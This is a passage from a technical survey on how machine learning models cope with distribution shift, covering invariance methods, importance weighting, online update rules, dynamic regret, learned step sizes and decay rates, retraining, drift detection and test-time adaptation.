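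Other researchers had mixed results even with coloured digits. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used the original IRM code and tried two ways of dividing such images into environments, but IRM never did better than ERM. Each label in that dataset had two colours. If the labels had no colours in common, colour would have predicted the label equally well in every training environment, so IRM could not have distinguished it from a stable clue. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reversed the original task in some experiments, making colour the stable clue and the digit the changing one. IRMv1 failed more clearly in these versions, which suggests that its success depends partly on which clue is stable.

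### Comparisons with well-tuned ERM

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ERM with eight methods designed to generalize to new environments, including IRM and group DRO. They trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets, holding out one environment at a time for testing and trying the same number of settings for each method. No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point. Their version of ERM also beat the best previously published averages on the four datasets they checked, probably because they used larger networks, randomly altered the training images and tuned carefully.

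They chose the settings in three ways, and on Colored MNIST the way they chose mattered more than the training method. The Colored MNIST scores average over all three environments, each hidden in turn, so they aren't comparable with the 66.9% in the original test.

| Data used to choose the settings | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, IRM | All seven datasets, ERM | All seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
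| Held-out data from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM had a large advantage on Colored MNIST only when the researchers chose its settings using labelled data from the test environment. A network that uses colour scores better on held-out data from the training environments, so an engineer who relies on those data will probably set λ too low. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

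Their comparison also has a weakness. They note that in the datasets other than Colored MNIST, the environment changes how images look but probably not how they relate to labels. For example, a dog has the same label in a cartoon and a photograph. IRM therefore had few changing dependencies to remove, so Salaudeen and colleagues' argument about misspecified benchmarks applies. IRM did beat ERM where researchers deliberately reversed a misleading clue, as in the text experiments of *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*.

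Wild-Time is still the most relevant evidence on changes over time, and no invariance method consistently beat ERM in it. IRM can do much better than ERM after a known kind of reversal, but there is little evidence that it helps with the mixture of changes that usually occur after deployment.

### Failures without a misleading clue

Both IRM and group DRO assume that the main problem is an unreliable correlation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, argue that networks can also fail because of features that were never correlated with the label.

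They began with networks that already perform well on new kinds of images, such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on a very large collection of images and captions. For each of these teachers, they trained a student network with the same design but random starting weights to reproduce the teacher's internal representation of each image. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's representations and tested it on familiar and unfamiliar images. The students matched their teachers on familiar images but did much worse than them on unfamiliar ones. On the tests based on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, the students closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the teachers.

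Zhang and colleagues argue that misleading correlations can't explain this, since they should affect teacher and student about equally. But underspecification could be part of the explanation, because the student copied its teacher only on the training images.

Their own explanation comes from a mathematical model of a two-layer network. Each input contains core features, which determine the label, and background features, which are independent of it. During training, the background features are always positive. Many units come to respond to one class and stay at zero for the other. A ReLU unit learns only from examples that activate it, so such a unit learns almost entirely from one class. Each step that strengthens its response to that class's core features also strengthens its response to the background. Examples from the other class would cancel this effect, but they don't activate the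 unit.

For example, suppose the core features add 1 to a unit's input for its own class and subtract 1 for the other class, while the background adds 0.8 for both. The unit outputs 1.8 for its own class and 0 for the other, so it separates them well. If the background later changes and subtracts 1.2, the input is negative and the output is 0 for both classes. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network trained this way can have almost no loss on data like its training data but a substantial loss after the background changes. In a linear network, the two classes do cancel out, and the background has almost no influence.

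This failure comes from a covariate shift, and a fixed function that uses only the core features would be right before and after the shift. IRM's penalty is not designed to prevent this failure, because the background isn't a misleading clue to the label in any environment.

The proof covers only two-layer networks with two classes, and the evidence for deep networks is less direct. In the student networks, units responded to only a few classes and were less selective on unfamiliar images. When the researchers added red pixels at random to ordinary photographs, a deep network's learned features visibly changed colour. They suggest restricting training to directions that contain only core features, but nobody yet knows how to find these directions without being told which features are core.

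### Weighting the training data towards later inputs

Under covariate shift, an engineer can adjust the training data to resemble the later inputs. This method, called importance weighting, multiplies the loss on each training example by p_test(x)/p_train(x), the density of the input in later data divided by its density in the training data. The expected loss after the change is

∫∫ L(y, f(x, w)) p_test(y|x) p_test(x) dy dx.

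Replacing p_test(y|x) with p_train(y|x), which is the same under covariate shift, and multiplying and dividing by p_train(x) gives

∫∫ [p_test(x)/p_train(x)] L(y, f(x, w)) p_train(y|x) p_train(x) dy dx,

which is the expected value of the weighted loss on the training distribution. The weighted average over old examples therefore estimates the later loss without any new labels. It requires unlabelled later inputs to estimate the ratio, and every kind of input that occurs later must also occur in the training data. No weight can make up for a kind of input that is missing.

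Suppose y = x² and the model predicts wx. In training, x is 1 in 80% of examples and 2 in the rest, and later these shares swap. The importance weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for x = 1 and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for x = 2. Unweighted training gives w = 1.5 and a later error of 0.85, while weighted training gives w ≈ 1.94 and a later error of 0.19. Weighting also increases random error, because the result depends mostly on the few examples with large weights. By a standard formula, 10,000 training examples with these weights give about as much precision as 3,100 unweighted ones.

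To correct for a concept shift as well, each loss would need the weight

[p_test(x)/p_train(x)] × [p_test(y|x)/p_train(y|x)].

The second ratio depends on the new relation, which unlabelled inputs don't reveal. In the one-input example, the distribution of x₁ stays the same when ρ falls from 0.8 to −0.8, so every importance weight is 1 and training still gives the outdated weight of 1.8. Giving more weight to recent examples can help, but only because their labels reflect the new relation.

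The same formula applies to validation. In the earlier bank example, first-time customers rise from 20% to 80% of applicants, so the weights are again 0.25 and 4. With the old error rates of 10% for returning customers and 30% for first-time ones, the weighted validation error is

0.8 × 0.25 × 10% + 0.2 × 4 × 30% = 26%.

Weighted validation would estimate the later error correctly if only the mix of customers had changed. But the error rates rose too, so it underestimates the true figure of 35% by 9 points.

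### Why the weights lose their effect in deep networks

In the example with y = x², weighting helped because the model was too simple to fit both inputs and had to make errors on one or the other. A model that included x² would fit both perfectly, and the weights would make no difference. Deep networks can usually fit all their training examples, so importance weighting may not affect them at all.

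Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class more heavily than the other by factors of up to 256. Early in training, the networks predicted the more heavily weighted class more often. After 1,000 passes through the data, the class weighting had no clear effect. Networks trained with the 17 different weightings agreed with one another about as often as networks that differed only in their random initialization. The effect of weighting also faded when they fine-tuned a language model to recognize paraphrases.

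The usual loss function for classification explains why. When an example is on the correct side by a large margin m, its loss is approximately e^(−m). Multiplying the loss by a weight c gives

c·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln c)),

so a weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by making all its outputs larger. As the margins grow, a difference of 5.5 matters less and less. For linear classifiers, earlier theory had shown that the boundary approaches the one with the widest gap between the classes, whose position doesn't depend on the weights.

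These experiments weighted examples by class, as one would for a label shift, but the argument applies equally to weights based on the inputs. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore the effect of weighting the examples. A penalty on large network weights restored some of it by limiting how far the margins can grow. Byrd and Lipton found this remedy unsatisfactory because the strength of the correction then depends on a penalty unrelated to how the data have changed.

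Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained the fading formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, in terms of margins and the solutions that gradient descent favours. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weighting can still matter if training stops after a limited number of steps, depending on how it affects the margin and how well it balances the old and new distributions.

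Sagawa and colleagues sampled each group equally often, which has much the same effect as weighting. They also tuned the penalty on large weights and stopped training when the worst group's validation accuracy was highest. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 63.7% to 88.0% on the birds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on hair colour, but fell slightly on the sentence pairs, from 66.4% to 64.8%. So weighting can work in deep networks, but an engineer needs suitable validation data to know when to stop training. Weighted validation doesn't have the fading problem, because it scores a finished network without changing its weights.

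### The price of ignoring useful clues

A network that ignores every changing clue gives up accuracy while those clues predict the label. In the training environments of Colored MNIST, the best rule that uses only the digit is right 75% of the time, compared with 85% for colour. Once the colours reverse, the digit rule is still right 75% of the time and the colour rule only 10%. The digit rule is more accurate overall only if more than about 13% of the images come after the reversal. An engineer who expects a short or unlikely reversal might reasonably keep using colour, unless the errors would be especially harmful.

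Requiring invariance can increase error much more if an important input is missing. For a prediction of vx₁ in the one-input example, the derivative in IRM's penalty is 2v(v − 1 − ρ). With training regimes at ρ = 0.8 and ρ = −0.8, it is zero in both only if v = 0. With a large enough λ, IRM therefore ignores x₁ and always predicts zero. At ρ = 0.8, this gives ten times the lowest possible error. If the network also received x₂, the weights (1, 1) would be invariant and exactly right, so requiring invariance would not increase the error.

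A changing clue may also remain useful after it reverses. In the test environment of Colored MNIST, colour points to the wrong label 90% of the time, so a network that adjusted for the reversal could predict the opposite label and be right 90% of the time, 15 percentage points better than the best invariant rule. A majority vote over five recent labelled images would detect the reversal about 99% of the time, but a network that receives only the current image can't use the earlier ones.

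## Updating weights as labelled data arrive

A model can use earlier images if each label changes the weights when it arrives. Its predictions then depend on the current input and, through the weights, on the labelled examples so far. Engineers have worked with such methods since about 1960, mostly for linear models, for which they can calculate how closely the weights follow a changing dependency.

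### Three update rules

A linear model predicts w·x, the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. When the label y arrives, the error is e = y − w·x. The rules below differ in how far they move the weights in response to this error.

Least mean squares (LMS) moves each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input:

w ← w + αex

The constant α is the step size. LMS is gradient descent on the squared error of the latest example, and the usual rule for training deep networks is the same apart from a more complicated gradient.

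Recursive least squares (RLS) looks for the weights that minimize a discounted sum of all past squared errors,

Σ γ^(t−s) (yₛ − w·xₛ)²,

where t is the current step, s runs over the past steps and γ is the forgetting factor. With γ = 0.99, an example loses half its influence in about 69 steps. RLS doesn't have to store the examples, because a matrix P summarizes how precisely they determine each weight:

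k = Px / (γ + xᵀPx)

w ← w + ke

P ← (P − kxᵀP) / γ

The vector k, called the gain, replaces the αx used in LMS. If the update did not divide by γ, both P and the gain would shrink towards zero as examples accumulated, and the weights would stop changing.

The Kalman filter starts from a model of the drift itself. Before each example, the right weights take a random step with covariance matrix Q, and each label contains noise of variance v. P is now the uncertainty about the right weights:

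P ← P + Q

k = Px / (v + xᵀPx)

w ← w + ke

P ← P − kxᵀP

RLS and the Kalman filter handle correlated inputs better than LMS because their matrix P compensates for the correlation. If two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, LMS corrects an error in the difference between their weights nine times more slowly than an error in the sum of the weights. But for a network with a million weights, P would have a trillion entries, which is why deep learning mostly relies on gradient descent.

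Another weakness of RLS is that P grows exponentially while the input is zero. With a single input and γ = 0.905, dividing P by γ at each step makes it about 22,000 times larger after 100 steps. The weight then jumps to fit the next informative example almost exactly, including its noise. In the Kalman filter, P grows only by Q at each step, and the engineer can choose a different drift for each weight.

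### Lag against noise

Suppose a model has one weight, and the right value for that weight takes a random step of variance 0.01 before each example. The input is always 1 or −1, and the label noise has variance 1. The excess error is the expected squared gap between the model's weight and the right one, which adds to the unavoidable error of 1 from the label noise. If the weight is frozen at the right value, its excess error is 1.0 after 100 steps and 10 after 1,000.

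With LMS, the gap shrinks by the factor 1 − α at each step, but the new random step and α times the label noise add to it. Its variance V therefore settles where

V = (1 − α)²V + 0.01 + α²,

which gives

V = 0.01/[α(2 − α)] + α/(2 − α).

The first term is the error from the weight lagging behind earlier movements. The second is the error from following noise.

| Step size α | Error from lag | Error from noise | Excess error |
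|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.503 | 0.005 | 0.51 |
| 0.095 | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.333 | 0.35 |

Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, give a formula for the best constant step size when the noise variance is 1 and the drift variance is q:

α = [−q + √(q² + 4q)] / 2.

For q = 0.01 this is 0.095. The gains of the Kalman filter and of RLS with a forgetting factor of 0.905 both settle at the same value. If the random steps and the noise are Gaussian, no other method can get below 0.105 in the long run.

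The Kalman filter performs this well only if the engineer knows the variances. If the drift variance is set 100 times too low, the gain settles near 0.01 and the excess error is 0.51. If it is set 50 times too high, the gain is 0.5 and the excess error is 0.35. Even these badly tuned filters have less error than the frozen weight after about 50 steps, because their error stops growing.

A sudden change involves the same trade-off. In the one-input example, the right weight falls from 1.8 to 0.2 when ρ changes from 0.8 to −0.8. LMS with a step size of 0.095 closes 90% of this gap, on average, after 23 labels. With a step size of 0.01, it needs about 230.

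### What theory guarantees

In practice, nobody gives the engineer the variance of the drift. Research on online learning looks for guarantees that hold for any pattern of change, provided there isn't too much of it. The usual yardstick is dynamic regret,

Σ fₜ(wₜ) − Σ fₜ(uₜ),

where fₜ is the loss at step t, wₜ are the learner's weights and uₜ are the weights of a comparator that may change at every step.

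A comparator with fixed weights would set too low a standard when the data change. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) gives an example in which the loss is w² for the first half of the run and w² − 2w for the second, so the best weight moves from 0 to 1. The best fixed weight is 0.5, and its average loss is 0.25 higher than that of a comparator that switches halfway. A learner that only matches the best fixed weight has the same excess loss, however long the run.

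*Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) notes that, in the worst case, no learner can make dynamic regret grow more slowly than the number of steps T. If a coin toss before each example decides whether the right weight is 1 or −1, the comparator can use the right weight every time, while the learner can only guess it.

Besbes and colleagues therefore put a budget V on the total change, which they measure by adding up the largest change in the loss of any allowed weight at each step. For convex losses, which have no separate local minima, a learner that observes noisy gradients can keep its dynamic regret to the order of V^(1/3)T^(2/3). For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, the rate is √(VT). They prove that no learner can guarantee a better rate in either case.

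One way to reach the first rate is to restart gradient descent every Δ steps. Within a block of Δ steps, its regret against the best fixed weight is of order √Δ, so all T/Δ blocks together add T/√Δ. The best fixed weight in each block also lags behind the moving optimum, which adds at most 2ΔV in total. The two amounts balance when Δ is about (T/V)^(2/3). Gradient descent with a constant step size proportional to (V/T)^(1/3) does equally well without restarts. For a million steps, and leaving out constant factors, the rates come to:

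| Total change V | Regret per step, convex | Regret per step, strongly convex | Steps between restarts, convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 100 |

If the total change grows in proportion to T, so does the regret. Besbes and colleagues place most problems studied with Kalman filters in this class. The random-step example also belongs there, since the right weight moves by about 0.08 in an average step and never settles, although strictly the theory doesn't cover it because the weight can drift without limit. For drift of this kind, the theory shows only that some excess error per step will remain, while the Kalman calculation gives its size.

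Choosing the restart length or step size requires a guess at V, and a bad guess weakens the guarantee on regret. Over a million steps, if an engineer guesses that V is 1 when it is actually about 32, the guaranteed upper bound on regret per step is about 0.3, compared with 0.03 for the right guess, again leaving out constants.

Later methods avoid the guess. The method in *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama, 2025) keeps a probability distribution over possible weights instead of a single set. After each label, it multiplies the probability of each candidate by a factor that falls exponentially with the candidate's loss. It then mixes in a small share, 1/T, of the original distribution, so that no candidate becomes too improbable to return when the dependency changes. For squared and logistic losses, the regret is of order dT^(1/3)M^(2/3), apart from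 logarithmic factors, where d is the number of weights and M is the total distance the comparator moves. The best possible rate for convex losses in general is √(T(1 + M)), which grows faster with T. However, even for squared loss, the computation at each step is proportional to T.

*On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* (2026) disproves what it calls a widely held conjecture that a learner that does well in every interval of time must also have low dynamic regret. In some cases, a learner has the best possible regret against a fixed comparator in every interval but not the best possible dynamic regret, which is measured against a moving comparator.

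All these guarantees assume convex losses and a label after every prediction. A deep network's loss isn't convex in all its weights, but it is usually convex in the last layer's weights if the earlier layers stay fixed. The comparator also has to use the same kind of model as the learner, so a learner with low dynamic regret can still predict poorly if both lack an input such as x₂.

### A step size for every weight

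A single step size is a compromise if some dependencies change and others don't. Degris and colleagues tried a model with two weights. The right value of the first was always 0, while the right value of the second had a 50% chance of flipping between 1 and −1 every 20 steps. After trying many pairs of constant step sizes for a million steps each, they found that the best were 0 for the first weight and about 0.33 for the second.

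Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, proposed a method that learns such step sizes from the data. It is called incremental delta-bar-delta (IDBD), and for each weight i it computes

βᵢ ← βᵢ + θexᵢhᵢ

αᵢ = exp(βᵢ)

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢexᵢ

hᵢ ← hᵢ · max(0, 1 − αᵢxᵢ²) + αᵢexᵢ

Here hᵢ is a fading sum of the recent changes to the weight, and θ sets how fast the step sizes change. If the latest error pushes the weight in the same direction as the recent changes, the weight was moving too slowly, so its step size grows. If the pushes keep alternating in direction, the weight is mostly following noise, so its step size shrinks.

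RMSProp and Adam, two standard optimizers for deep networks, also adjust each weight's step size, but they do so by dividing it by the typical size of recent gradients. On the two-weight problem, RMSProp changed both step sizes by about the same amount, because both inputs had the same variance and shared an error. In some runs its step sizes ended further from the best pair than they began.

Degris and colleagues then tested a single weight whose drift changed speed every 50,000 steps. Their formula gives a best step size of 0.91 when the weight's random changes have a standard deviation of 3, and 0.095 when the standard deviation is 0.1. Faster drift causes larger errors and therefore larger gradients. RMSProp reduces the step size when gradients grow, but faster drift requires a larger step size. IDBD kept its step size close to the best value.

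IDBD has not replaced these optimizers, partly because θ is hard to set. When Degris and colleagues varied the size of the flipping weights between 0.1 and 10, the best θ changed by five orders of magnitude, while the best step size for plain gradient descent stayed the same. Another reason is that Sutton derived IDBD for linear models, and extending it to every layer of a deep network is still an open problem.

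### A forgetting rate for every weight

Step sizes control how fast a weight takes in new information. Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, adapt how fast it loses old information. Their method, FADE, builds on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each update:

wᵢ ← (1 − dᵢ)wᵢ + αexᵢ

The decay rate dᵢ gives the weight a memory of very roughly 1/dᵢ steps. Engineers normally choose one rate for the whole network, but FADE learns one for each weight:

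cᵢ ← cᵢ + θexᵢgᵢ

dᵢ = exp(cᵢ)

gᵢ ← gᵢ · max(0, 1 − dᵢ − αxᵢ²) − dᵢwᵢ

The trace gᵢ estimates how the weight would have differed if cᵢ had been slightly higher. For a positive weight, gᵢ is usually negative, because a higher cᵢ means more decay and so a smaller weight. If gᵢ is negative and a larger weight would reduce the latest error, cᵢ falls and the weight decays more slowly.

The first test used 20 inputs, 15 of which had no effect on the target. The other five had weights of 1 or −1, and one of these weights changed sign every 20 steps. Always predicting zero would give a mean squared error of 5 without label noise and 6 with noise of variance 1.

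| Method | Error without noise | Error with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent (SGD) | 3.628 | 5.119 |
| SGD with fixed decay | 2.726 | 4.087 |
| FADE | 1.653 | 3.044 |
| IDBD | 1.486 | 2.937 |
| IDBD with fixed decay | 1.301 | 2.718 |
| FADE and IDBD combined | 1.246 | 2.646 |

FADE's decay rates settled near 0.02 for the inputs that mattered and near 0.9 for the rest, which wipes out a weight almost at once. Most of the improvement over SGD comes from treating the weights differently, whether with FADE or IDBD. In the case without noise, IDBD with learned decay rates has only 4% lower error than IDBD with a fixed decay.

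In the second test, a student network learned to reproduce the 20 outputs of a teacher network. The researchers randomly flipped signs in the teacher's last layer, every 500 steps for seven of the outputs and every 7,500 steps for another seven, and left the remaining six alone. They used FADE only in the student's last layer, where its derivation holds because the prediction is a linear function of the weights. Over the final 500,000 of two million steps, the mean squared error with FADE was 0.0073, compared with 0.0138 for AdamW, the best of the standard methods, which adds fixed decay to Adam. A well-chosen fixed decay in the last layer alone reached 0.0099, which suggests that much of the gain came from applying decay only in that layer.

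The third test was a pure concept shift. A network classified images of handwritten characters into 47 classes, and every 2,500 images the researchers shuffled which label belonged to which class. A network frozen before a shuffle would be right about 2% of the time afterwards. With FADE in the last layer, the network averaged 80.7% over 2,000 shuffles, including the mistakes it made while relearning. Weight clipping, the best earlier method on this task, reached 61.2%, but the best fixed decay in the last layer nearly matched FADE at 80.1%. FADE's advantage was slightly larger when 24 of the classes kept their labels, at 84.6% against 83.0%.

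FADE is more useful when the right decay rate is unknown. With fixed decay in the last layer, accuracy ranged from 53.1% to 80.1% depending on the rate, while FADE reached at least 68.2% from the same starting rates. Applying the same updates to all layers lowered FADE's best result to 53.5%, so it is not yet a method for whole networks. Long training on changing data can also damage a network's hidden layers.

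The tests also suit weight decay unusually well. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, which is a sensible default when a weight may flip between 1 and −1 or a label may move to any class. If the right weight drifted from 1.8 to 1.4, this pull would add error. Ramesh and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its results on the changing data, which an engineer can't do before those data arrive.

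### Retraining at intervals

Many organizations prefer to retrain a model every week or month, check the new version and freeze it until the next round. The engineer then has to choose how much old data to include. In the random-step example, averaging the last n estimates of the weight gives an excess error of

0.01(n + 1)(2n + 1)/(6n) + 1/n

immediately after retraining. The best window is 17 labels, with an error of 0.121. A window of five gives 0.222, mostly from noise, and a window of 100 gives 0.348, mostly from lag. If the engineer uses all the data since the beginning, the error keeps growing and is about 3.3 after 1,000 steps.

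The best window, 17 labels, has a slightly higher excess error than the Kalman filter's 0.105 because it weights the latest 17 labels equally and ignores older ones. Freezing the weights between retrainings usually adds more error. With this window, the average excess error is 0.166 when retraining every 10 steps and 0.616 when retraining every 100.

Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, analyse how to weight data from past periods. They assume that many small, unpredictable changes raise or lower the probability of different regions of the data. If βₖ is the share of weight given to the period k steps before the next one, the expected excess loss is proportional to

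E[(W_next − Σ βₖWₖ)²] + Σ βₖ²rₖ.

W is the random factor by which a region's probability has changed in a given period. The first term is the mismatch between the next period and the weighted mixture of past ones. The second is sampling noise, and rₖ is larger for periods with fewer examples.

Three common practices are special cases. If sampling noise dominates, it is best to pool all the data with equal weight. If the shifts dominate, the best weights depend on how the random factors develop over time. When each factor depends directly only on the one before it and successive periods are strongly correlated, most of the weight should go to the latest period. When temporary disturbances partly hide a slower drift, exponentially declining weights are best, as in RLS.

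In a test on the yearbook portraits from Wild-Time, RIDER refitted the last layer of existing networks with weighted data from before 1970. Accuracy on later portraits rose from 80.9% to 84.0% for networks trained with ERM, but did not improve for those trained with group DRO. The scores without RIDER varied by several points between runs, and some of the gain may come from refitting the last layer rather than from the weighting. The refitting used no labels from after 1970, so the result is about choosing better fixed weights rather than tracking changes as they happen.

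A second test was closer to tracking. Jeong and colleagues refitted a linear model every week to predict the next day's volatility of 15 stock indices between 2006 and 2012. RIDER was more accurate than either weighting all the data in its window equally or using only the last ten weeks. It did about as well as ordinary exponential weights, and its own weights were similar to these on average. Exponential weights with a well-chosen forgetting factor are therefore hard to improve on when labels arrive steadily.

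RIDER can estimate its weights by comparing the averages of chosen quantities from period to period. In the volatility test, the chosen quantities were the model's inputs, so a change in P(y|x) alone would not have affected their averages. Jeong and colleagues report some further gains on New York taxi rides when they chose quantities that respond to such changes.

### Waiting for an alarm

An engineer can also leave the model alone until a drift detector raises an alarm. The cumulative sum test (CUSUM) is a common detector, which can keep a running total of the squared errors above some tolerated level c:

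S ← max(0, S + e² − c).

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. For the one-input model with its weight frozen at 1.8, the expected squared error is 0.36 before the reversal and 2.92 after it. With c = 1 and h = 10, S stays near zero before the reversal and rises by about 1.9 per label after it. The alarm comes about seven labels after the reversal, and false alarms occur less than once in 300,000 labels.

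Slow drift is harder to detect. In the random-step example with c = 1.5, S does not tend to rise until the weight has been frozen for 50 steps, when the excess error is already 0.5. Continuous updating would have done much better by then. A lower c would trigger the alarm earlier but cause more false alarms.

After an alarm, the learner must also decide what to do with the old data. Naghdi and Baheri (2026), in *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits*, correct or store old data instead of discarding them. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions and sees only that action's reward. If the right weights drift steadily, their method estimates the drift per step and adjusts each old reward to what it would probably be now. For repeating cycles, it gives more weight to data from the same part of earlier cycles. For recurring regimes,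 it uses CUSUM to detect a switch, then reloads the stored model that best explains the latest rewards.

The table gives the total reward lost relative to always choosing the best action.

| Kind of change | Best simple rule | Loss with that rule | Loss with corrected or stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift | Sliding window | 51.0 | 43.8 |
| Repeating cycle | No forgetting | 344.1 | 172.2 |
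| Three recurring regimes | Periodic restarts | 140.6 | 57.6 |
| Drift with sudden changes | Sliding window | 385.7 | 272.0 |
| Simulated choice of portfolio | Exponential discounting | 115.2 | 82.8 |

No single way of forgetting was best on all five problems. The improvements partly reflect the experimental design, because four of the problems were fully artificial and the researchers matched the method to the kind of change in each. For cyclic changes, they also gave the method the length of the period. With an unfamiliar kind of change, an engineer would first have to work out the pattern, and correcting old data for the wrong pattern could do more harm than discarding the data.

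### Late and missing labels

So far, each label has arrived before the next prediction. If it arrives D steps later than that, the right weight has taken D further random steps, and the lowest possible excess error rises from 0.105 to

0.105 + 0.01D.

With a delay of 100 steps, the error is about 1.1, more than ten times as high. A better update rule can't remove this extra error, because no available label contains information about the latest steps. Drift detectors and retraining windows have the same delay, and IDBD and FADE learn their rates from errors that are already out of date.

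Updating can even be worse than freezing. If ρ switches between 0.8 and −0.8 every 100 steps and the labels arrive 100 steps late, a learner that follows the labels perfectly will always use the weight for the previous regime, with an error of 2.92. A weight frozen at 1.8 has an average error of 1.64, and one frozen at 1.0 has an error of 1.0. A learner that recognized the alternation could do better than either fixed weight, but only by predicting the switches.

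Missing labels raise the error less if they are missing at random. If only every tenth example in the random-step problem gets a label, the best gain rises to 0.27, because ten steps of drift accumulate between labels. The average excess error is then about 0.33, which is three times the excess error with every label but still far below that of a weight frozen for a long time.

Labels are often not missing at random. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 one-year loans, and 100 of the borrowers will default at times spread evenly over the year. After six months, 50 have defaulted and nobody has finished repaying. If the bank trains only on loans with a known outcome, every recent example is a default. If it counts the other 950 as repaid, the default rate looks like 5% instead of 10%. Waiting the full year gives correct labels but delays training on these loans by a year.

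The bank also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If a group of borrowers becomes more reliable after the model has started rejecting all of them, the bank will get no labels that show the change. Bandit methods address this by sometimes trying an uncertain choice. Thompson sampling, which Naghdi and Baheri use, draws random weights from the learner's current distribution and picks the action that looks best under them. If the learner also discounts old data, it becomes less certain about an action it has stopped taking, so it eventually tries that action again. For a bank, this means making some loans mainly to learn whether the borrowers repay.

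Without labels, LMS, RLS and the Kalman filter have no error e to correct, so they leave the weights unchanged.

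## Adapting a deployed network without labels

Inputs usually arrive long before their labels, so engineers have looked for other signals to guide changes to a network. Test-time adaptation changes part of a deployed network using only the unlabelled inputs it receives. It can't measure the prediction error without labels, so it uses the statistics of the activations, the confidence of the predictions or the loss on a side task. None of these signals depends on the true labels, which limits what they can correct.

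### Recomputing normalization statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalization layers. For each feature, the layer subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images. After training, the network normally uses fixed values of μ and σ from the training data.

The normalization mean and standard deviation saved from training no longer fit if fog or a dirty lens changes the activations. Suppose a feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in training, so an activation of 3 is normalized to (3 − 2)/1 = 1. Fog then turns every activation a into 0.5a + 3. The same scene now gives an activation of 4.5, which is normalized to (4.5 − 2)/1 = 2.5 with the training statistics. On foggy images, the feature has mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5. Normalizing with these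 values gives (4.5 − 4)/0.5 = 1 again, without changing the learned weights.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this method on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of added corruption, such as noise, blur and snow. Small batches give unreliable statistics, so they mixed the old and new values:

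μ = [N/(N + n)] μ_old + [n/(N + n)] μ_new,

and did the same for the variance. Here n is the number of new images, and N sets how many images the old statistics count for. The accuracy of a standard 50-layer network rose from 39.2% to 48.6% with batches of eight images, and to 50.7% with all the images that shared a corruption.

The method needs a change that affects many inputs in the same way. When the researchers mixed images with different corruptions, the error fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images did not benefit either, perhaps because that training had already made them robust to such corruptions.

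A change in the mix of classes can make the update harmful. Suppose a feature is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. In a batch of only dogs, its mean is 1, so subtracting the mean removes the signal that identifies them. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) points out that test-time adaptation often gets its excellent results in mild conditions, where each batch has one type of shift and a shuffled mix of labels.

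### Minimizing the entropy of predictions

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, went further and also adjusted γ and β. Their signal is the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities,

H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

which is low when the network is confident in one class c. They chose it because confident predictions are more often correct and because corrupted images tend to produce higher entropy. Tent repeats four steps:

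1. Normalize the activations with the statistics of the current batch.
2. Predict a label for every image in the batch.
3. Calculate how the average entropy would change with each γ and β.
4. Move γ and β in the direction that lowers the entropy, and use the new values for the next batch.

The parameters that Tent updates make up less than 1% of the network, and the others stay fixed. On ImageNet-C, Tent had an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for updating the normalization statistics alone. For a network trained on photographs of house numbers, it reduced the error on handwritten digits from 18.2% to 10.0%.

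In the opposite direction, from handwriting to house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%, probably because most of the initial predictions were wrong and greater confidence reinforced the mistakes. Tent also did not reduce error on two test sets that researchers had made by repeating the original data collection, although error was higher on both than on the original test sets.

### Training on a side task

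*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a task whose labels can be generated automatically. A program rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts the angle. During ordinary training, the network learns both to recognize the object and to predict the rotation, using shared early layers and a separate branch for each task.

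For each new image, the network takes ten gradient steps on the rotation task, which update the shared layers, and then classifies the image. The standard version discards these updates before the next image. An online version keeps them and takes one step per image, so it can accumulate information about a corruption that persists across images.

A short calculation shows when this helps. If l_m is the loss on the main task and l_s the loss on the side task, a small step of size η on the side task changes the main loss by about

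−η ∇l_m · ∇l_s.

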